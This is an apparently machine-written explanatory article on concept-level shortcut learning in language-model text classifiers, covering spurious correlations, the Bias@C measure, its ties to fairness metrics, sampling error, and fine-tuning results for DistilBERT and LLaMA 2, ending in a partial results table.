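# Concept-level shortcut learning in language models

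## What a concept-level shortcut is

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review, or "toxic" or "non-toxic" for an online comment. Most classifiers now start from a language model, a neural network already trained on a large body of text, and learn the task from labeled examples. If most of the examples on one subject have the same label, the model may learn to predict that label whenever the subject appears, a tendency called a concept-level shortcut.

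Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the idea with example reviews in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. Two training examples, one praising a burger and the other a bar's salsa, are labeled "positive". Two more, about an airport and a business that shut within six months, don't mention food and are labeled "negative". When given a review that calls a Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming", the model predicts "positive". It cannot have learned anything about the words "Thai steak" from the training examples, because they don't appear there, but the steak is food, like the burger and the salsa.

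The example is an illustration, not a result. The same review also describes the French dip as having "looked delicious", so a model could reach the wrong answer from the word "delicious" alone, without relying on the concept of food. Much of the later research depends on distinguishing word-level shortcuts from concept-level ones.

A *concept* is a general subject, such as food, service or music, that a text can express in many different words. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature of a text and a label that holds in the training data, even though the feature is not a valid reason for the label. For example, reviews that mention burgers may often be positive, but mentioning a burger doesn't make a review positive. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a model uses to make predictions. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model doesn't use.

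A language model can learn a task from labelled examples in two ways. *Fine-tuning* trains a pre-trained model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *In-context learning* does not change the weights. A user writes a few examples into the prompt, followed by the new text, and the model continues the pattern. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, a concept-level shortcut occurs when most texts that feature a concept, in either the training data or the prompt, have the same label, and the model "inappropriately" relies on that association. The definition therefore combines a fact about the data, a fact about the model and a judgement that the reliance is a mistake. Counting can establish the fact about the data once somebody has marked which texts contain the concept, but the other two parts are harder to establish.

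### Shortcuts in the wording

Most of the older research concerns surface features, which are properties of the wording itself, such as a particular word or the overlap between two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The second method fails when the roles are switched, because "The actor was paid by the judge" contains all the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

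The training data did little to favor the harder method. In MNLI, a widely used collection of such sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in which word overlap leads to the right answer and 261 in which it misleads. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another simple rule about words like "not" and still rely on overlap everywhere else. McCoy and colleagues then used templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs with full word overlap, in only half of which the premise implies the hypothesis. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which was then one of the best language models available. BERT was almost always right when the correct answer was "entailment", the label for implication, but it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and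 "The lawyer called the judge".

The overlap shortcut has persisted in models since 2019. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples, although it is the correct answer for only half. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for a prompted LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The model scored 98.9% on pairs where overlap gives the right answer and 42.3% on pairs where overlap misleads. The second score is higher than most of the 2019 scores, which were below 10%, but still lower than the 50% expected from random guessing. Results from a model of this size don't show how the largest current systems perform.

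A surface feature can be as small as one name. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-counting classifier to film reviews and found that "Spielberg" pushed it towards "positive". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, but his name doesn't itself express praise. To separate spurious words from genuine ones, Wang and Culotta ask whether the label would change if a different word stood in the same place. They approximated an answer by searching the data for closely matching contexts. A positive sentence containing "under the direction of spielberg" matched one containing "under the direction of kevin", which was also positive, so the name made no difference. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", and the label flipped. Human annotators still had to decide which words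 counted as spurious in the examples that trained the method. Wang and Culotta report 96% agreement among them for single words.

A correlation in the training data is a shortcut only if the model relies on it, so Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for the correlation and the reliance separately. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, which means that the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. To test whether a classifier relies on such a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to remove the pattern from a text while preserving the relation between its two sentences, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. They confirmed reliance on nine of ten patterns in BERT but only six in RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data. RoBERTa did not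 rely on the patterns tied to "contradiction" that BERT used.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for surface patterns used by sentiment classifiers, which perform the task in the food example, and found none. Their method only handles patterns that a programmer could write as a true-or-false test on the text, and such a test is much easier to write for a word or punctuation mark than for a subject such as food. Their result therefore leaves open whether sentiment classifiers use concept-level shortcuts.

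### Shortcuts from groups of people

Demographic attributes are groups of people that a text mentions or to which its author belongs, such as a gender, race or religion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) describes a toxicity classifier that Dixon, Li and colleagues built at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements that mentioned a group, such as "I am a gay man", because the word "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word are labelled "toxic", compared with 9.6% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' general test set.

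Dixon and colleagues distinguish this "unintended bias" in a model from unfairness in how the model is used. If a website deletes every comment above some toxicity score, people will find it harder to discuss topics that call for the word "gay". If moderators instead read the high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones as they go, comments with that word appear sooner and other comments appear later. If the moderators publish all the acceptable comments at once, the bias may harm nobody.

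For their measurements, they narrowed the question in steps, from whether a model performs better for some groups of people, to whether it performs better on comments *about* some groups, to whether it performs better on comments containing certain identity terms. They listed 51 such terms by hand. The last step replaces a concept with a list of words, so it misses comments that are about gay men but use no word on the list. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) returned to the concept in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They released nearly two million online comments, now known as CivilComments, and human annotators recorded which identities the comment refers to for 450,000 of them.

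### What sets a concept apart

A program can check whether a text contains the word "never" or "Spielberg", but no such check exists for a concept such as food, or size in shoe reviews. The words that Zhou and colleagues found most strongly associated with size in Amazon's shoe reviews included "small" and "sizing", but also "9m", "8w" and "95". A reviewer can also discuss size without using any of these words, for example by writing that her toes hit the front of the shoe.

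Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, describe a classifier that labels "lackluster performances" as positive because the word "performances" appeared mostly in favourable film reviews in its training data. Zhou and colleagues study the corresponding concept, acting, in film reviews. A complaint about wooden lead actors would trigger a shortcut based on acting but not one based on the word "performances", because it concerns acting without using that word.

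Most classification datasets also lack labels for concepts such as food or music. CivilComments exists because people cared enough about fairness to pay annotators. CeBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, is another exception, in which people have marked food, service and ambiance. For their other datasets, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, propose the concepts and decide which texts contain them, so its labelling mistakes affect every measurement on those datasets.

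A demographic attribute is also a concept by the definition above, since a text can refer to Muslims or to women in many ways, but the objection to using it as a shortcut is different from the objection to using food. Wang and Culotta point out that a spurious correlation often doesn't reduce accuracy, because the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. Accuracy falls when the data change, as they would if Spielberg made a bad film. This is almost the only objection to a food shortcut, and a classifier that relies on food will do well as long as reviewers keep liking what they eat. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) even propose strengthening a concept shortcut when a model will only be used on data like its training data, such as a model trained on one hospital's records and used only in that hospital.

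The same policy would be hard to defend for identity terms. On a site where most comments containing "gay" are abusive, a filter that relies on the word may score well for years while deleting harmless comments from people who mention that they are gay, and its accuracy doesn't justify those deletions.

The three categories overlap in practice, and researchers can also classify shortcuts in other ways. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) treats dialect markers, links between gender and profession, and actors' names within a single framework. It sorts shortcuts by whether the label causes the feature, a common cause produces both, or the selection of the data links them. Any of these could skew food reviews towards "positive". For example, satisfied diners may be more inclined to describe what they ate, in which case the label causes the feature.

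### An earlier study of topics

Zhou and colleagues call themselves the first to investigate spurious correlations "at a general concept level". Four years earlier, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) had studied a similar problem in *Topics to Avoid*. They trained a classifier to identify a writer's native language from a text in English. Such a classifier should use traces of the native language in the writing, such as unusual prepositions. Theirs relied on subject matter, and a mention of Sweden was enough for it to predict Swedish. Its accuracy was 52.5% on Reddit posts by native speakers of ten languages in forums about Europe, but fell to 25.7% on posts in unrelated forums.

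Earlier methods for removing such a confound needed it to be labelled in advance. Kumar and colleagues derived it from the data. They scored how strongly each word is associated with each native language, then used the scores to compute a distribution over "topics" for each text, with one topic per language. They trained the classifier against a series of adversaries, which are additional networks trained to recover the topics from the classifier's internal representation of the text, and adjusted that representation to make the topics as hard as possible to recover. On essays by learners of English, this slightly improved accuracy on essay questions absent from training, from 58.3% to 60.4%. On Reddit, it reduced accuracy in the unrelated forums, the most important test, from 25.7% to 22.9%.

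This is much the same worry as Zhou and colleagues', and Kocak and colleagues list the study among the forerunners of their own work. But a topic in Kumar and colleagues' sense is just the set of words that go with a label, so it has no definition apart from the label. A concept does, which is why a reader can decide whether a review mentions food without knowing the rating. The topic words are mostly names of countries, cities and politicians; the list for Swedish begins with "sweden", "swedish", "swedes" and "stockholm". When Kumar and colleagues masked just the 20 words most strongly associated with a native language, accuracy in the Europe forums dropped from 52.5% to 32.8%. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network, which they trained from scratch, so it had no pre-training from which it could have learned that Stockholm and Malmö are related.

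Zhou and colleagues' claim holds if read narrowly. They marked named concepts in texts independently of the label and measured how much pre-trained language models rely on those concepts, both after fine-tuning and when prompted. Kumar and colleagues did none of this. Earlier work had made the broader point that a text classifier may learn the subject of its examples instead of the task.

### Rival explanations of a biased prediction

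Suppose a model favours "positive" for reviews that mention food. Zhou and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model uses the concept of food. They suggest that language models represent related words similarly, so what a model learns about burgers carries over to steak. If so, the bias should extend to dishes that were not in the training examples, and deleting any short list of food words should leave most of the bias in place.

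A few common words could also cause the bias by themselves. The model might have learned to respond to "food", "delicious" and "burger" but not to the general concept of eating. Masking those words should then remove the bias, and a word the model had not learned to respond to, such as "steak", should not trigger it. The drop that Kumar and colleagues saw after masking 20 words fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar test on reviews, with ten words per concept, and some bias remained. Either a true concept shortcut or one based on somewhat more than ten words would produce that result. A model could also do both, responding strongly to a few frequent words and more weakly to others close in meaning.

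The link between concept and label may also be legitimate, in which case the model is not making a mistake by using it. Zhou and colleagues chose concepts whose presence, in their judgement, should not affect the label, including comedy for film reviews. Kocak and colleagues noticed that most film reviews marked as containing "humor" are positive, and they consider that link worth keeping, citing psychological research that connects humorous expression with positive emotion. The two groups do not strictly contradict each other, because comedy is a genre and humour is a quality. Still, a remark like "it made me laugh" involves both, and it is about as good a reason as any to label a review of a comedy positive.

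Shoe size is a harder case. In Zhou and colleagues' data, reviews that mention size lean negative, presumably because buyers bring up size when a shoe does not fit. If so, a mention of size is evidence of a complaint, and the link will probably hold in next year's reviews. That would satisfy a standard that requires only that a link hold in new data. The link is still spurious by Wang and Culotta's standard, because they count a feature as genuine only if one would expect it, all else being equal, to help determine the label, and "I ordered a size nine" does not help determine whether a review is negative. Bias@C, the measure that Zhou and colleagues introduce, compares a model's accuracy on texts with and without a concept, so its value is the same under either standard.

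## How concept bias is measured

To test whether a classifier relies on the concept of food, researchers must first identify which test reviews mention food. They can then compare the classifier's predictions on those reviews with its predictions on the rest. A mistake at either step can suggest a shortcut that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

### Labelling texts with concepts

To label texts with GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues first asked it to name the concepts in each text and counted how often each concept came up. For each dataset, they took the most frequent concepts and picked two or three that they judged irrelevant to the label. GPT-3.5 then marked which of the chosen concepts each text contained. They gave it five examples with correct concept labels, followed by a batch of five reviews, and asked it to list the concepts "explicitly mentioned" in each review, or answer "none".

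Zhou and colleagues ran this annotation twice at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word, and at 0.7 two runs on the same review can give different answers. The researchers kept only the texts and labels on which both runs agreed. This filter removes labels GPT-3.5 assigned by chance, but not mistakes it makes consistently, because both runs used the same model and prompt. For example, the words "explicitly mentioned" could lead both runs to leave out the review by the buyer whose toes hit the front of the shoe, because it never mentions size. The filter also discards borderline texts, so the measurements mostly concern reviews in which the concept is fairly plain.

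Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's labels against the human labels in *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 real reviews with one aspect changed, such as the food or the noise, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then marked each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the text expresses no view of it. On the concept "service", GPT-3.5 matched the human labels in 90.4% of cases. The human annotators agreed with one another 92.9% of the time on average, and Zhou and colleagues take the closeness of the two figures as a sign that GPT-3.5's labels are reliable.

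The check covers only one concept, service, in one dataset, CeBaB. Service is probably an easy concept to detect, since a mention of a waiter is easier to spot than a comment on "style" in a shoe review. About two thirds of the CeBaB texts with a majority label for service express a view of it, so a program that always answered "service" would be right about two thirds of the time. It is also unclear from the 90.4% whether GPT-3.5 more often missed the concept or marked it as present when it was absent.

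The effect of labelling errors depends on which texts are mislabelled. Suppose that one in ten texts labelled as containing food doesn't contain it, and that one in ten of the others does. If the errors are unrelated to how well the classifier handles a text, each group's accuracy moves a tenth of the way towards the other's, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. Random errors therefore make a shortcut look weaker than it is. Other errors could inflate the gap. For example, GPT-3.5 might be more likely to detect food in a rave about a dish than in a passing compliment, and the rave is also easier to classify as positive.

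*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) addresses the same problem in studies of racial disparities, where researchers often have only an estimated probability that a person belongs to a group. The error depends partly on whether group membership predicts the outcome even after accounting for the data used to estimate membership. When researchers cannot correct the error exactly, the paper proposes a bound on its size. Zhou and colleagues give no such bound for their concept labels.

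Once texts have concept labels, the skew in the data is simple to compute without a classifier. Kocak and colleagues used GPT-4o to assign concepts and merge similar ones, then ranked the concepts by their mutual information with the label. For a concept c and labels y, this is the sum over the labels of P(c,y) · log[P(c,y) / (P(c)P(y))], which is zero when the concept and the label are unrelated. The sum grows with both the concept's frequency and its skew. If 80% of the texts on each of two concepts are positive, but one concept occurs in 40% of all texts and the other in 20%, the more common concept scores twice as high.

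### Deriving Bias@C

Zhou and colleagues start from the condition that a classifier without the shortcut should be equally accurate on texts with and without the concept when their true label is the same. They compare texts with the same label because the labels are already skewed. If 80% of food reviews are positive, a perfect classifier will predict "positive" more often for food reviews than for others, so comparing raw predictions would wrongly make it look biased.

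For each label i, let Δᵢ be the accuracy on texts with that label that contain the concept, minus the accuracy on texts with that label that don't. The condition is that every Δᵢ equals zero. Now suppose that the classifier has learned to predict "positive" whenever food comes up. Positive food reviews become easier for it, since the shortcut leads to the right answer, so Δ₁ rises above zero. Negative food reviews become harder, so Δ₀ falls below zero. With two labels, the measure of concept bias is the distance between the two gaps:

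Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

A positive value means the classifier leans towards "positive" when the concept is present, and a negative value means it leans towards "negative". The measure can range from −200 to 200 percentage points. A classifier that labels every food review "positive" and every other review correctly would score 100.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation goes:

| | With food | Without food | Gap |
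|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on positive reviews | 98% | 94% | +4 |
| Accuracy on negative reviews | 90% | 93% | −3 |
| Average of the two | 94% | 93.5% | +0.5 |

Bias@C is 4 − (−3), or 7 points. The bottom row gives the other two figures Zhou and colleagues report, Acc@C and Acc@NoC, which are the accuracy on texts with and without the concept. They compute both after randomly discarding texts until every label is equally common, following Chew and colleagues. Without this step, a classifier that predicts "positive" too often would seem more accurate on food simply because most food reviews are positive. In the example, with 80% positive reviews, its accuracy on food would be 96.4% instead of 94%.

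Acc@C and Acc@NoC hardly differ here, even though the classifier treats food reviews differently. Their difference is the average of the two gaps, (Δ₁ + Δ₀)/2, so gaps of opposite sign cancel. A shortcut produces gaps of opposite sign because it raises accuracy on one label and lowers it on the other. Zhou and colleagues found this with music in film reviews, where Bias@C was about 12 points but the two accuracies differed by less than 3. The accuracies are still worth reporting because they show how well the classifier performs on each kind of text.

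### The link to fairness research

Researchers who study discrimination had already developed this kind of comparison for groups of people. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a criterion called equalized odds, which requires a classifier's prediction to be independent of a protected attribute, such as race, given the true label. With two labels, the true positive rate (the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive) and the false positive rate (the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive) must each be equal across groups. Zhou and colleagues start from this condition but apply it to groups of texts, such as those that mention food.

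With two labels, Bias@C is twice the average odds difference, an existing fairness measure. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit for detecting bias, defines this measure as the average of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate between two groups. In the example, the classifier labels 98% of positive reviews with food "positive", against 94% of those without, a gap of 4 points. It also labels 10% of negative reviews with food "positive", against 7% of those without, a gap of 3 points. The average is 3.5, half of Bias@C. The relation always holds because a loss of accuracy on negative texts is a rise in false positives. Halving a two-label Bias@C therefore makes it comparable with average odds differences in the fairness literature.

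A Bias@C of zero is a weaker condition than equalized odds. According to *FairBalance* (2021), equalized odds holds perfectly only if the average odds difference and the gap in true positive rates are both zero. Suppose a classifier is 5 points more accurate on food reviews than on other reviews, for each label. Its Bias@C is zero, but it violates equalized odds. This is mostly an advantage for studying shortcuts, because such a classifier does not favor either label on food reviews.

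Worst-group accuracy, another common measure, is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by splitting the test texts by both feature and label. For the invented classifier this is 90%, on negative reviews that mention food. Ravuru and Srivastava used it on CivilComments, where two labels and eight identities make sixteen groups. Unlike Bias@C or an overall average, it shows how accurate the classifier is on the group it handles worst. But it can be low for reasons unrelated to the concept. A classifier that is 70% accurate in all four groups of the example would have a worst-group accuracy of 70% and a Bias@C of zero.

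Ravuru and Srivastava also use a comparison that is roughly half of Bias@C. They take texts that contain a surface feature but whose true label is not the one associated with it, such as negative reviews that mention food, and check whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often than it does when the feature is absent. They treat a gap only as a reason to test further, because something else in those texts could have caused it.

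### Five labels instead of two

Two of the datasets that Zhou and colleagues use, Amazon's shoe reviews and CeBaB, have ratings of one to five stars, numbered 0 to 4. For these they define Bias@C as the average of Δᵢ − Δⱼ over all pairs of labels in which i is the higher. Five labels make ten pairs. The gap for the top rating, Δ₄, enters with a plus sign in four pairs. Δ₃ has a plus sign in three and a minus sign in one, which leaves two. Δ₂ has two of each and drops out. The whole average reduces to

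Bias@C = (4Δ₄ + 2Δ₃ − 2Δ₁ − 4Δ₀) / 10

Because Δ₂ drops out of the formula, Bias@C does not detect a shortcut to the middle rating. Suppose a classifier gives three stars to every review that mentions food and rates all other reviews perfectly. Δ₂ is zero and the other four gaps are each −100 points, which cancel in the formula, so Bias@C is zero. Acc@C would fall to 20%, which would reveal the problem. If the classifier instead gave every food review four stars, Bias@C would be 20, and if it gave them all five stars, Bias@C would be 40. With two labels, the same behaviour gives a Bias@C of 100, so values from five-label and two-label datasets are not on the same scale.

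The formula also does not account for the direction of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60% of true three-star reviews, whether or not they mention food. If its mistakes are all four-star predictions when food is mentioned and all two-star predictions when it is not, mentioning food shifts its predictions towards higher ratings, but Δ₂ is still zero. The same pattern could occur at two and four stars. Equalized odds, applied to five labels, would detect this shift because it compares the whole distribution of predictions, whereas Zhou and colleagues' condition compares only how often the prediction is right.

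The published formula also contains an error. It numbers the labels from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 labels, but divides by the number of pairs among n items. With five labels, n is 4, so the formula divides by six instead of ten. With two labels, n is 1, so it divides by zero. The two-label version, Δ₁ − Δ₀, follows only if n is the number of labels, so the error is probably in the notation. If Zhou and colleagues did divide by six, their five-label values are two thirds too large.

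It is also unclear whether they computed the five-label values from only two groups. In discussing the paper's limitations, they describe the measure as a difference in accuracy between positive and negative groups, and elsewhere they count four and five stars as positive and everything else as negative. If they did use those two groups, a shortcut to three stars would show up as a lean towards "negative".

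### Gaps that no shortcut causes

Bias@C compares different reviews, and reviews that mention food may differ from other reviews in many ways. If food reviews are longer and therefore easier to classify, whatever their label, both gaps rise together and the subtraction removes the effect. But the subtraction does not remove the effect if the concept makes one label harder to classify than the other. For example, an unhappy diner who mentions the food may well say it was good before complaining about the waiter, and such mixed reviews are difficult for any classifier. Accuracy on negative food reviews would then be lower even if the classifier had learned nothing about food in general.

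Some concepts are also associated with words that express an opinion. Zhou and colleagues' list of words associated with style in the shoe reviews begins with "stylish" and includes "frumpy". "Stylish" is praise, so a classifier should treat it as a sign of a good rating. But the classifier will then be more accurate on positive reviews about style than on other positive reviews, which raises Bias@C. "Frumpy" has the opposite effect. How far the two effects offset each other depends on how often buyers use each word, which the list doesn't show because it ranks words by strength of association.

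Humour in film reviews raises the same difficulty. Kocak and colleagues assume in their formal set-up that concepts are correlated with the label but don't cause it, yet they would keep the link between humour and positive reviews. So even a causal definition doesn't settle which links a classifier should use. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) leave that decision to the analyst and the application, using film genre as an example. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, then his name in a review is a good sign for a comedy and a bad sign otherwise. A classifier that used both the name and the genre would predict ratings better than one that ignored genre, but whether it should use genre depends on what the predictions are for.

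Data of the kind that Bias@C uses cannot show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, however much of it there is. Hardt and colleagues prove this for every measure computed only from the true label, the group and the classifier's output. Their argument also applies to shoe reviews. Suppose one classifier scores the wording of a review and adds a fixed amount whenever the review mentions style. Another scores only how much the buyer likes the look of the shoe, which is directly relevant to the rating and also correlated with mentions of style. Most people would say that only the first uses a shortcut, but both can produce the same data.

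Hardt and colleagues construct a pair of cases like these in which the outputs are statistically identical. Half of the examples have the attribute, and 88% of those are positive, compared with 12% of the rest. If each classifier predicts "positive" for scores above zero, its accuracy on positive examples is 98% with the attribute and 50% without. On negative examples, its accuracy is 50% with the attribute and 98% without. Bias@C is therefore about 95 points for both classifiers. Yet each score is the best predictor of the label that the available features allow, so a classifier can have a large Bias@C because it uses the evidence well.

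Adding a neutral remark about style to a text would distinguish the two classifiers, because it would raise the first one's score and leave the second's unchanged. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier *counterfactually invariant* to a property if changing that property, with everything else the same, never changes the prediction. Such edited texts are scarce, so Veitch and colleagues work out how an invariant classifier would behave on ordinary data, which depends on how the data arose. In a review, for example, the star rating and the text both express an opinion that the reviewer already had, and they treat the rating as a cause of the text. In that case, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of the property among texts with the same true label, which is the condition behind Bias@C.

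In other tasks the text determines the label. BoolQ, one of Zhou and colleagues' datasets, consists of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that supplies the answer. If some outside factor links the concept to the answers in such a dataset, an invariant classifier should predict "yes" equally often with and without the concept. This condition generally conflicts with the one behind Bias@C, which is right for such data only if the link comes entirely from how somebody selected the examples. The measure therefore has a firmer basis for reviews than for BoolQ. Even for reviews, a value of zero doesn't prove invariance, since a classifier might raise its score for some food reviews and lower it for others, with no effect on average.

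CeBaB's texts come in pairs that differ in one aspect, so the effect of an edit can be measured directly. Abraham and colleagues average the change in a classifier's output between the two texts of each pair. They do the same for the human ratings, which shows how much the output should change. When crowdworkers removed a favourable view of the food, human ratings fell by 1.02 stars on average, and when they removed an unfavourable one, ratings rose by 1.37. A BERT model trained to predict the ratings changed its predictions by −0.82 and +1.00 for the same edits. It reacted to food somewhat less than people did, so this comparison is no evidence that it gave food too much weight.

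Those figures also show that praise for the food and complaints about it shift the rating in opposite directions. Bias@C groups the two together because it labels the concept only as present or absent. However, the edits have a drawback for studying shortcuts, because they remove an opinion about the food and not just a mention of it.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well methods that take less work predict the effect of an edit. One method took the average difference in predictions between reviews with different values of a concept. It did worse than finding another real review with the desired combination of aspects and using the model's prediction for that review. Unlike Bias@C, the averages in this test didn't hold the true rating fixed, so the result is a reason for caution about group comparisons but doesn't directly test Bias@C. Researchers who insert a shortcut themselves know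 which link is spurious, so they can instead reverse that link in the test data.

### Sampling error

Bias@C combines four accuracies, each estimated from a limited number of texts, and Zhou and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty. Their test sets for Yelp and for film reviews contain 4,000 texts each. Suppose that such a set has 2,000 texts per label, that 200 of each 2,000 contain the concept, and that the classifier is 90% accurate in all four groups. The concept's frequency and the accuracy are assumptions made for illustration. The standard error of Bias@C is then

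√[2 × (0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.9 × 0.1/1,800)] ≈ 0.032

or about 3 points. A measured value of 7 would have a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 texts with the concept. The standard error would fall to 1.9 points if half of the texts had the concept, or to 1.8 points if accuracy were 97% and the group sizes stayed the same. It covers only chance variation in which texts ended up in the test set. Retraining the same model from a different random start also changes the result somewhat, so Abraham and colleagues average their results over five training runs.

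Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, was more pessimistic about such measurements. He considered a system that is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that don't, and calculated that it would take 11,903 examples to call the system biased with 95% confidence. That is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose. With the 3,160 examples in WinoBias, the gap would have to be at least 9.75 points. He deliberately used a cautious bound that assumes the greatest possible variance. For a system with about 90% accuracy, the standard formula would require only about 550 examples, split evenly between the two kinds of sentence. The cautious figure is too strict for most purposes, but a gap of a few points on a few hundred texts is weak evidence by either method.

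Averaging over many concepts doesn't necessarily remove the effect of sampling error. Zhou and colleagues summarise some comparisons by the mean absolute value of Bias@C. Because this measure ignores the sign, chance alone pushes it above zero. With a standard error of 3.2 points and no true bias, the expected absolute value is about 2.5 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling error similarly distorts many measures of differences in performance between groups. They propose a corrected estimate of how much a model's performance varies across groups. On one real dataset, the differences between groups were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not after the correction.

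## Fine-tuning on reviews and questions with skewed concepts

Zhou and colleagues tested whether skewed training data cause concept bias. They trained classifiers on ordinary datasets and on copies in which one concept always came with the same kind of label, then measured Bias@C for both kinds of classifier on ordinary test texts. They fine-tuned two models, one from 2019 and one from 2023, and presented the study in August 2024 at ACL, a language processing conference.

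### Datasets, concepts and models

Four of the five datasets contain reviews, and the fifth, BoolQ, contains yes-or-no questions.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Shoe | shoe reviews | 5 | 70,117 | 8,000 | size, color, style |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2 | 14,956 | 4,000 | acting, comedy, music |
| Yelp | reviews of local businesses | 2 | 34,184 | 4,000 | food, price, service |
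| CeBaB | restaurant reviews | 5 | 7,350 | 2,000 | food, service, ambiance |
| BoolQ | questions with passages | 2 | 2,393 | 2,000 | country, history |

Positive reviews outnumber negative ones in the original data for ten of the twelve review concepts. The exceptions are size in the shoe reviews and service on Yelp. Most of the imbalances are mild, but Zhou and colleagues single out style in the shoe reviews, music on IMDB and food on Yelp as highly skewed.

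Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of the weights in the smaller model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with about 66 million weights. They trained LLaMA 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method requires less computation; it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W, a model with LoRA multiplies it by W + BA, and training changes only B and A, which are long and thin. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Adding BA can therefore change the model's behaviour in only a limited number of directions, but that is often enough to learn a classification task.

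### The biased training sets

Zhou and colleagues built a separate biased training set for each concept. Among the texts that contain the concept, they kept only those with the more common kind of label. For food on Yelp, they deleted every negative review that mentions food. For service on Yelp and size in the shoe reviews, they deleted every positive review that mentions the concept. In BoolQ, they kept questions about countries only if the answer was "no" and questions about history only if the answer was "yes".

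A mention of food in the biased CeBaB data narrows the rating to four or five stars, since both count as positive, but doesn't determine which.

Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, and that 4,000 mention food, of which 2,400 are positive. The filter deletes the 1,600 negative food reviews. Every remaining review that mentions food is positive, while the share of positive reviews among the rest is still 43%. But the dataset has also shrunk to 8,400 reviews, and the overall share of positive reviews has risen from 50% to 60%.

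Both classifiers are tested on the same texts, which removes one problem with Bias@C. If negative food reviews are harder to classify than other negative reviews, they are harder for both classifiers. That could explain a large Bias@C on the original data, but not, by itself, a change after filtering. The change is therefore better evidence about the effect of the training data than either value alone.

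### DistilBERT became more biased

The table gives Bias@C, in percentage points, for all fourteen concepts. The second column shows which label the filter kept.

| Concept | Kept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, biased | LLaMA 2, original | LLaMA 2, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
| Shoes: color | positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
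| Shoes: style | positive | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
| IMDB: comedy | positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Yelp: service | negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Yelp: price | positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| CeBaB: food | positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
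| CeBaB: service | positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| CeBaB: ambiance | positive | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| BoolQ: country | no | −1.22 | −18.90 | −9.72 | −9.67 |
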